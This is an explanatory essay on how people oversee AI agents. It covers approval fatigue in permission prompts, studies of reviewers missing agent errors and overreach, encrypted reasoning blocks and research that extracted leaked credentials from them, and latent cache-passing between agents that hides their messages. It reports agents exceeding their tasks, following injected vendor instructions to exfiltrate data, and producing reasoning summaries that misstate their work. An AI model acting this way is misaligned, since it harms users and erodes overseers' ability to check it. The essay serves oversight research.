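Rubber-stamping can be a reasonable response to prompts that reveal little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

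Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall rate of harm in either mode.

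### Reviewers who expect trouble

People do much better when warned. The developer Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, and analysed 409,000 of their decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). The players knew it was a test, and about 34 per cent of the commands were threats. On average, they caught about two thirds of the threats.

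Some players caught every threat only by rejecting nearly everything. While 35.2 per cent of players caught every threat, only 20.8 per cent did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Mistakes also depended heavily on how a command looked. Players missed only 11.7 per cent of blatantly destructive commands, but they approved "npm run analyze" 64.7 per cent of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed that it ran a script that sent data to an outside server. They blocked a harmless but alarming-looking command, which pointed the software at a company's internal package store, 59 per cent of the time. Based on those two commands alone, a player's approval would multiply the odds that a command was harmful by about 1.6. These are extreme examples, but anyone who can disguise a harmful command as a routine one can exploit this weakness.

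Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software, which matters because agents now also handle email, travel and shopping. In the experiment, 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for instance by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and Yan calls these overreach. Each person used one of three permission designs:

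- In the first, the participant allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, a model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, the participant set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

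Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 46.1 per cent in the second group and 66.8 per cent among those who wrote their own rules. The last figure is partly due to selection, since the "never" rules had already removed some of the actions that people objected to most. But the rule-writers also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach in total than the first group.

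The rules failed mainly because people did not decide in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant requested approval. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private data, where every action in the script was overreach, 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

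Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, even though the rule-writers' protection was weaker. A company would therefore learn little about d by surveying its approvers about their sense of control.

Overreach is milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people allowed it, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. Excluding the call, that group approved about 32 per cent of overreach instead of 40. No real money or messages were at stake, and participants took about eleven minutes on average. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the randomised phase, although the result was similar without them.

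### Checking a finished task

Approvers often see a record of what an agent did and have to decide whether the result is right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each involved twelve employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results in the ordinary interface, which lists every step with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three added items, and she believed it,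 but the shopping cart in the browser had only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process had looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly, since a sensible sequence of steps can still include one that the agent carried out badly.

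For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected 2 of 24 correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. They also spotted errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

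With twelve participants, the study could detect only large effects. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Still, the new interface's green ticks could plausibly explain the rise in confidence, because they appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if that record was wrong.

### Habituation, automation bias and loss of skill

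Psychologists and engineers studied these failures long before language models. Three explanations come up repeatedly, and they work over different lengths of time.

Habituation is the quickest way for people to start rubber-stamping. People respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out not to matter, and when the signal is a permission prompt, this is often called approval fatigue. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that watching for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what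 they are, just as they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Habituation also makes approval records hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that offers to stop asking after the tenth approval may therefore be granting permanent permission based on answers people gave because they were tired.

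Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect alert people, like the participants who examined a trace for four minutes and found the process reasonable. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem behind this bias, since engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. She wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they seem acceptable in general.

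Skill takes longer to lose, but Bainbridge observed that operators who had once run a plant by hand could lose it after a period of only monitoring. They would then have to take over when something had already gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, and that later generations wouldn't have it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process back to manual.

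Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a developer who mostly approves code writes less of it and so gets worse at judging it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers of AI systems train on approvals as evidence of success. If the reviewers were tired, this training will favor plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident, which makes the next round of review even harder.

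In the experiments above, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits habituation, and the confident acceptance of wrong answers fits automation bias. None of the experiments followed the same reviewers for months, so they can't show loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues base that explanation on research in other fields, developers' accounts of their own work, and some early studies of people using language models. Loss of skill is a reasonable prediction, but none of the work cited here measures how quickly developers who approve agents' code lose the ability to judge it.

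### Better prompts and fewer decisions

A defender of approval steps can accept all this and blame the design. The testers saw a stream of short technical commands, nearly all harmless. People might pay attention again if software asked them only about things that mattered and explained the consequences. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since it still recommends that users personally review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

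Some good evidence supports the part about explanation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines permission requests that seem harmless on their own. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request itself doesn't show the problem.

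Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5 per cent. The last interface contained the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of the consequence, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Volunteers using it approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests. They also approved fewer of the safe requests, 85.8 per cent compared with 91.7 per cent with the conventional prompt.

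Most of the gain came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the estimate is compatible with no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were organised. The statements of consequence were always correct in this experiment, but in practice monitoring software would have to produce them. When Hossain and colleagues tested that software, it detected 89.2 per cent of violations, and it can't show reviewers the ones it misses.

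The table compares how informative approval was in studies that report rejections of both good and bad items. The last row is the earlier illustration, which mixes two settings.

| Setting | Share of bad items | d | f | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | Half | 68% | 13% | 0.37 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | Half | 76% | 14% | 0.28 |
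| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old interface | Half | 54% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | Half | 54% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% | 0.43 |
| Claude Code, testers' d with users' f | One prompt per session | 14% | 3% | 0.89 |

A factor of 0.28 would be well worth having, but in every study with a factor of 0.60 or below, more than a third of the items were bad and participants had been told to judge them. Nobody knows whether stating the consequence would still help on the eightieth harmless request of the day. A prompt that states the consequence also takes longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. At that rate, a developer who faced a hundred prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them and would soon look for the setting that turns them off.

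The first half of the reply therefore depends on the other half, fewer decisions. Yan's second design is a fair test of this. The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, seven of which concerned overreach. Filtering out harmless requests didn't by itself make people more critical of the rest. Participants approved slightly more overreach than those who saw every prompt, though the difference could easily be chance. The session was too short to cause much fatigue, so the design might do better over a working day.

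In weightier decisions, an agent can sway an expert's judgment. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, ran a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether a policy should continue. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), identifies the agent as Claude Code. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The participants, who didn't know this, went with the agent's choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

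The participants were experts making a handful of important decisions in their own field, which is about as favourable as conditions get for human judgement. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake and the trial doesn't measure d. Some participants may have had no strong view and seen no reason to argue. Still, an expert's agreement was weak evidence that she would have reached the same conclusion alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the agent's, which fits this case well. They consider better tools necessary but not sufficient, partly because explanations can be wrong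 or anchor the reader. They also want breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, which an interface can't provide.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own d by planting known errors among the artifacts and counting how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these tests, which they call canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break or retraining. They also propose tracking whether review times shrink while approvals stay constant, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

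Of these measures, only planted errors test detection directly. An employee who stared at the sealed block for ten minutes every morning would score well on review time without detecting anything. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the organisation also has to estimate f by having someone check a sample of what the reviewer rejected.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 3 of 20, her observed rate is 15 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. Planting hundreds would narrow the interval, but it would also change the behaviour being measured, because people who come to expect planted errors look harder, as the players in Wauters's game presumably did. A high score from a week full of planted errors may not carry over to a normal week. Bainbridge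 warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. She cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Test errors are also harder to create when the artifact is encrypted. A company's engineers can write a dangerous command themselves, but they need the provider's key to write a dangerous block of encrypted state. Without the key, they would have to mislead the agent in a test, perhaps with a forged invoice, save the block it then produced, and slip that block into the approval queue.

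## Encrypted state that only the provider can read

The sealed block in the payment example is a simplified version of something that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all send to their customers. The customer's software usually handles the real version without telling anyone or asking anyone to approve it, so most of the people involved only pass it on.

The encrypted state contains the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it can be much longer than the answer. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were used for reasoning. At 75 words per 100 tokens, the customer pays for nearly 770 words of reasoning and about 120 words of answer, but can read only the answer.

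### From the provider to the customer and back

The model needs its working again when it continues a task, for instance after a tool call. If the provider's server keeps nothing between requests, the working has to travel with the conversation:

1. The model writes its reasoning, followed by an answer or a tool call.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a key that the customer doesn't have.
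3. The response brings the customer the encrypted block alongside the readable output.
4. The customer's software stores both and carries out any tool call.
5. With the next request, the software sends back the history, including the block exactly as it arrived.
6. The provider checks the block, decrypts it and gives the reasoning back to the model, which continues from there.

The three companies use different names for the block. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a "signature" field on each thinking block, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI returns "reasoning items" with encrypted content whenever a customer has switched off storage or has an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data. Google's *Thought signatures* covers the equivalent for its Gemini models, which Google elsewhere compares to a "save state" for reasoning that has paused while a tool runs. (Providers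 can also encrypt compacted histories, which belong with compressed memories.)

If a required block is missing, the request may fail. Gemini 3 models return an error when the first tool call in any step of the current exchange lacks its signature. Anthropic's rule is strict only during tool use. Developers can leave out blocks from earlier exchanges, as long as they don't remove one that falls between two they keep. *About returnining 'reasoning item' when using function calling with reasoning models*, a developer's 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, describes an error for a tool call that was sent back without its reasoning item.

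These rules mostly protect the quality of the model's work. Google even documents a dummy value that developers can send when they have no signature, for example because another company's model made the tool call, though it warns that performance will suffer.

### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which scrambles the text so that it looks random to anyone without the key. It also computes a short code, the authentication tag, from the scrambled text and a secret key. When the block comes back, the provider computes the tag again. If even one character has changed, the tags don't match and the provider rejects the block. The tag can also cover unencrypted labels, such as the model's name.

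This description relies on tests by outsiders. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider had published a detailed account of its method by July 2026.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) examined Anthropic's signature field and found no sign of a true digital signature, which anyone could check with the signer's public key. (He is not the Green who surveyed oversight policies.) Only someone with the secret key can check an authentication tag, so the carrier can't confirm for herself that a block came from the provider. She can only send it back and see whether the provider accepts it.

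A valid tag shows the provider that the block is one of its own and that nobody has changed it. It doesn't show that the block belongs in the conversation where it appears, unless the provider includes details of the customer and the conversation in the data the tag covers.

### A flight, a taxi and two signatures

In Google's example of the exchange, a user asks an assistant to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi two hours before.

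The first request contains that sentence. The model returns signature A with a call to look up the flight. The customer's software looks up the flight and gets back a delayed status and a departure time of 12 PM. It then sends a second request with the user's sentence, the tool call, signature A and the result. The model returns signature B with a call to book a taxi for 10 AM. The software books the taxi and sends a third request with both signatures, and the model replies in ordinary text.

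A developer who reads this record can see that 10 AM is two hours before noon. She may also notice that the result doesn't make clear whether noon is the original departure time or the new one. If it's the original, the taxi will come too early. The visible call doesn't show whether the model resolved this ambiguity sensibly or failed to account for it, and any reasoning about it would be in signature B.

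She has four things she can do with signature B:

| Action | What follows |
|---|---|
| Keep it | Google sets no expiry date on signatures, so a stored conversation can resume much later. |
| Drop it | The model continues without that reasoning, or the request fails if the provider still requires the signature. |
| Return it | The model continues from its earlier reasoning, if the block passes the provider's checks. |
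| Publish it | Nothing in the block prevents this, and in a log it looks like harmless gibberish. |

She can't read or change the signature, and on newer models she also has less freedom to edit the readable text around it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the model, now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a thinking block are the same as when the model produced it. The check applies to every account on Anthropic's newest models and to new accounts on several others. If something has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the affected blocks. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning items when someone has edited the history before them. A customer can still correct an earlier message, but the model then loses the reasoning that came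 after it.

She can still learn a few things without reading the block. Its length grows with the amount of reasoning, OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, and anyone can time a response. She also knows which model sent the block, and depending on the provider, an unencrypted header may name it. Matthew Green showed that length and timing can reveal more than the amount of reasoning. When that amount depended on a secret the model had been told not to reveal, he could infer the secret from the block's length or the response time.

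The employee can't reliably judge the payment agent by the length of its reasoning, because an agent that has accepted a forged invoice won't necessarily reason for longer than one handling a genuine invoice.

### The summary is a different text

Customers can often get a readable summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic has a different model write the summary, which the model that did the reasoning never receives. Its newer models omit the summary by default, and no setting returns the original reasoning. OpenAI also offers summaries on request and withholds the raw text.

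Anthropic used to give customers more access to its models' reasoning. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic told customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. Panfilov and colleagues recovered some of the hidden reasoning and found many summaries that didn't match it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to find the minimum sum of distances in a pentagon, a problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. The summary describes orderly work with the law of cosines, right triangles and coordinates. In the recovered reasoning, the model starts by identifying the problem as a known one and gives the correct answer, 60, before doing any calculation.

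Someone who read only the summary would think the model had worked the answer out. This hardly matters for a competition problem, but in the payment example it would matter a great deal whether the agent had checked an invoice or had assumed it was fine and written up a plausible check. Panfilov and colleagues don't say how often summaries mislead, and they had no original text to compare with the text they recovered. The recovered text's length did closely match the token counts the providers reported, which is good evidence that it was roughly complete.

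Even the full reasoning may not accurately describe how a model reached its answer. The summary can introduce further errors, and the customer can't check for either problem.

### Why providers encrypt the reasoning

Providers give three main reasons for this arrangement, and they justify different parts of it.

One reason is storage. If customers hold the conversation, the provider doesn't have to keep it, so customers who don't want the provider to retain their data can still use reasoning models. This explains why customers carry the block, but not why they can't read it, since the provider could send plain text with an authentication tag to stop them from altering it.

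The second reason is to prevent copying. Competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's output, a practice called distillation, and reasoning is more useful for this than answers because it contains the intermediate steps. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model scored 68.4 per cent on a mathematics test when trained on answers alone, and 76.0 per cent when approximate reconstructions of the reasoning were added. Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the copy can inherit abilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. The concern is reasonable, although it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest.

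The third argument is that the reasoning can contain things the provider doesn't want to release. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning. They have a good reason not to train the reasoning this way, because doing so could make it less useful for detecting bad behaviour. If customers could read the reasoning, the provider would be under more pressure to clean it up. For oversight, this is the best of the three arguments, because hiding the reasoning may keep it informative, though that only helps if somebody monitors it.

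### Matthew Green's tests

Matthew Green became interested in the blocks when he saw an error message about a signature while setting up an agent. He spent a weekend testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks and published the results in May 2026.

Whenever he altered a block, the provider rejected it. But both providers accepted an unaltered block out of order, in another session, and even in a session that belonged to a different account. He inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. He also looked for signs that the model used the block's contents, since acceptance alone didn't prove it. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one session. When he reused the block from that session in a new session on another account, the same number appeared without prompting.

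The result was limited. When he told a model to think about sensitive data but not reveal it, it mostly followed the instruction, even after he moved the block elsewhere. He suspected that someone could get more out of the blocks but couldn't show it.

He reported both the reuse and the leaks through length and timing. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce what he reported, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its documentation for developers. He called that a fine decision, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

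### What people published without reading it

Evidence of harm to carriers appeared three months later. Developers often publish records of their agents' work, for instance so that others can reproduce a result, and these records include the encrypted blocks as well as the readable text. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks, an average of 47 per session. The people who published these blocks could not have read them.

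The blocks contained 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to paid services. These totals include benchmark sessions, some of which give the agent an invented person's passport and payment card. The items from real users' sessions included 62 of these keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses. Sensitive data appeared in 0.3 per cent of the blocks but 4.9 per cent of the sessions. A model labelled the data, so the exact counts are uncertain.

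In the genuine sessions, 64 of the 704 sensitive items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so users could not have found them. The model may have brought them in from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have deleted them from the readable text and left them in the block. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause, because the model restated the sensitive values in its hidden reasoning as it worked out what to remove.

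The other 640 items were also in plain view, so they can be blamed partly on careless users rather than on encryption. But careful editing of the readable text can't solve the problem. If those users had deleted the visible copies, the copies in the blocks would have remained, and the count of 64 would have gone up.

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers before publishing. All of them acknowledged the report, and the demonstrated extraction then stopped working. Anthropic has since also restricted thinking blocks on four of its newer models to the account that created them or a linked one. One reason it gives is that a shared or leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information that nobody can see by inspecting the transcript. In May, Anthropic had seen no security implications in blocks that worked across accounts. OpenAI now removes reasoning items that come from another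 organisation.

These measures reduce the danger of publishing a block, but they don't let anyone remove private information from one. Anthropic advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to delete every thinking block after the point where the secret first appears. Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing all the blocks before publishing a session in which the agent saw anything private. People can follow both rules without reading the blocks, but the model can no longer use the deleted reasoning if someone resumes the session.

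People who continue someone else's session face the reverse problem. Panfilov and colleagues showed that a reasoning block in a shared session could contain a stranger's instruction, which the model then followed. A valid authentication tag did not protect against this, because the provider's own model had produced the text.

### Who oversees when only the provider can read

A provider could argue that customers don't need to read the encrypted block because the provider can. The provider knows the model better than any customer does, and a scandal would badly hurt it. On this view, someone competent can oversee the reasoning, and the customer only passes the block along, as a courier delivers letters without reading them.

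The argument depends on what "can read" means. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff can't review the content. (It makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.) After the request, the customer has the encrypted block but OpenAI has only the key, so nobody at either company can read the reasoning.

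Other arrangements leave more room for human oversight. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. This makes it possible to review the data if a problem emerges during that time, but it gives customers less privacy and doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the data.

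Software can examine the content even when people can't, and this isn't necessarily worse than human review. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated reviewer caught far more than the human testers did. OpenAI already checks each interaction automatically for customers with zero retention, and in August 2026 it was testing a system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across related interactions. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff receive the alert's category and severity but not the underlying text. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in their own records.

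So software probably does the overseeing in many cases, though not always on the customer's behalf. Much of what providers look for is misuse by customers, including attempts to copy the model. Some of the monitoring also serves customers. For example, one risk OpenAI gives is an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop, which any customer would want to know about.

But a provider can't look for a problem it can't recognise. Suppose the payment agent's reasoning contains the sentence "This supplier has changed its bank details, so I'll use the new ones." Someone at the provider may be able to read this, but would take it for ordinary bookkeeping. The employee might know that the supplier has used the same bank for twenty years and would have phoned about a change, but can't read the reasoning. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, each has only part of the epistemic access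 that an overseer needs.

Reasoning text may be hard to understand even after it is decrypted. Panfilov and colleagues found some reasoning so clipped and garbled that they call it illegible, more often in OpenAI's models than in those of Anthropic or Google. A summary can make such a passage look clear, so a customer who sees only the summary couldn't tell that the provider might struggle to understand the original.

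The carrier can verify very little of this herself. When the API accepts a block, she has only the provider's word that it is authentic and intact. The API can also list the blocks it has dropped, so she may find out that the model is working without some of its earlier reasoning. She can check tool calls and their results, as in the taxi example, but she must rely on the provider's account of whether the summary is accurate, whether anyone or anything examined the reasoning, and what they were looking for.

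Hidden reasoning can't move money until the agent makes a payment request that a defender can see, so she could argue that seeing the tool calls is enough. This is a strong argument for putting limits and approval steps on actions. But checking tool calls works best when the action is visibly wrong. A payment on a forged invoice can look just like a payment on a genuine one, and a reviewer would then want to know why the agent made it.

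Letting only the provider read the reasoning is therefore a reasonable way to police misuse of the model, but a weak substitute for the customer's own oversight of her agent. How much she loses depends on how much she could have learned from the reasoning. With thousands of words a day, she might not have read it herself, but she could have had someone else read it, or searched it for a supplier's name after a suspicious payment.

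Panfilov and colleagues suggest ways to narrow the gap. Providers could tell customers when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning. They could delete reasoning after each turn so there would be nothing to leak, but then the model could not refer back to it and investigators would have no record of it. They could also stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which would let many more people examine it. Customers could then test how well the summaries had matched the reasoning, though only for models that many of them had stopped using. Competitors could copy that reasoning too, but it would be worth less to them once better models were available.

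## Latent vectors passed from one model to another

Latent vectors have no underlying text, unlike a block of hidden reasoning, which a provider can decrypt to read what the model wrote.

Suppose the company with the payment agent splits the work between two agents. The first reads invoices and suppliers' emails, and the second issues the payments. If the first agent sends a written note about each invoice, the employee can read it, and so can an auditor a year later. In several recent research systems, one agent instead passes part of its internal state to another, which continues from there. If the company's agents did this, the employee would see the payments but not what passed between the agents.

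### What a KV cache holds

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The stored lists are the KV cache. For each new token, the model computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value goes into the model's work on the new token. With query q, keys k₁ to kₙ and values v₁ to vₙ, the result is a weighted sum:

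w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

The weights add up to 1, and d is the number of entries in a key. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

The sum works the same way wherever the keys and values come from. If software places one agent's cache in front of another's, the sum runs over both, and the second agent continues as if it had processed everything the first one did. This requires the lists to have the right length and the numbers to play the same role in both models. The easiest way to ensure that is to make both agents copies of one model with different instructions.

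### Three designs for passing on a cache

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built the most direct version, LatentMAS. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver take turns on a question:

1. The planner reads the question and its own instructions, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of choosing a word, the planner takes the list of numbers from its last layer, adjusts it with a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in as the next token. It does this up to 80 times. Each round adds to the cache and produces no text.
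3. Software copies the planner's whole cache and places it in front of the critic's, layer by layer.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn.
5. The solver receives everything accumulated so far and writes the answer in words.

The method needs no training. Zou and colleagues report that, averaged over their benchmarks, the four agents generated about 71 per cent fewer tokens than four agents exchanging text and finished four times faster. They were also 2.8 per cent more accurate than the text agents and 14.6 per cent more accurate than a single model, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from using several agents. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 per cent alone, 75.0 per cent with text between agents and 75.3 per cent with caches.

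Different models can't share a cache this way. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, found that even two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, represent the same text with very different numbers. Their system, C2C, uses a trained converter. Both models process the question, then the converter computes a correction from the two caches and the software adds it to the receiver's cache. A learned switch determines which layers receive a correction. Fu and colleagues report accuracy 3.1 to 5.4 per cent higher than with text exchange, at 2.5 times the speed. In one test with two small models, text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for generating the sender's text, while C2C took 445 milliseconds. The converter has to be trained first, which Fu and colleagues did with 500,000 examples.

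The third design, *KVComm* (2025), sends only some of the layers, which reduces communication by up to a factor of three. It selects layers by how much attention their contents receive in the model, with a preference for certain depths. *KVComm* reports results comparable to or better than those of other methods.

These are research systems. Zou et al. and Fu et al. tested theirs on benchmarks, using open models of at most 14 billion parameters. Newer work such as *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) refines the same idea, again with four agents, only the last of which produces text.

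Moving caches between machines is an established technique for serving models. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) cites DistServe and Mooncake, which handle a prompt on one set of processors and generate the answer on another. In these systems, a single model continues its own work on a text prompt, so the cache doesn't replace any message. But a provider with this infrastructure could also start passing caches between agents inside its service, and customers might not notice because they would still receive the final answer as text.

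### A thousand tokens as text and as numbers

Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers. In its published configuration, each layer stores keys and values for eight heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. One token therefore takes up

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers

At the usual two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token. A message of 1,000 tokens is about 750 words, or roughly 4 kilobytes of plain text. Its cache contains nearly 74 million numbers and takes up 147 megabytes, some 37,000 times as much. Brito and Baquero measured about 279 megabytes per question, equivalent to about 1,900 tokens, with Qwen3-4B, whose cache has the same dimensions.

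Sending 11 of the 36 layers, as KVComm does in one test on Qwen3-8B, would reduce the 1,000-token message to 45 megabytes. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) addresses the same problem by compressing the cache when one agent passes it to the next.

The employee could print the numbers, but she would learn nothing from reading them. At one number per second without a break, the first token would take her more than 20 hours and the whole message over two years.

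People can't read a latent vector directly, partly because a single number in it rarely stands for a single thing. The superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a model could store three features in two numbers: "invoice" as (1, 0), "urgent" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "forged" as (−0.5, −0.87). If it combines features by adding them, an urgent invoice is (0.5, 0.87) and a forged invoice is (0.5, −0.87). Someone who didn't know the three directions couldn't tell from the minus sign that the invoice is forged. A real model has far more directions, and most of them are unknown.

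A dictionary of directions for one model wouldn't work for another model either, as C2C's need for a converter shows. The numbers for a piece of text also depend on what came before it. Fu and colleagues had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 per cent when it had never read the examples. The numbers for the question still held useful information from the deleted text, so a log of which words a cache covers doesn't fully record what the cache contains.

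### Swapping one message for another

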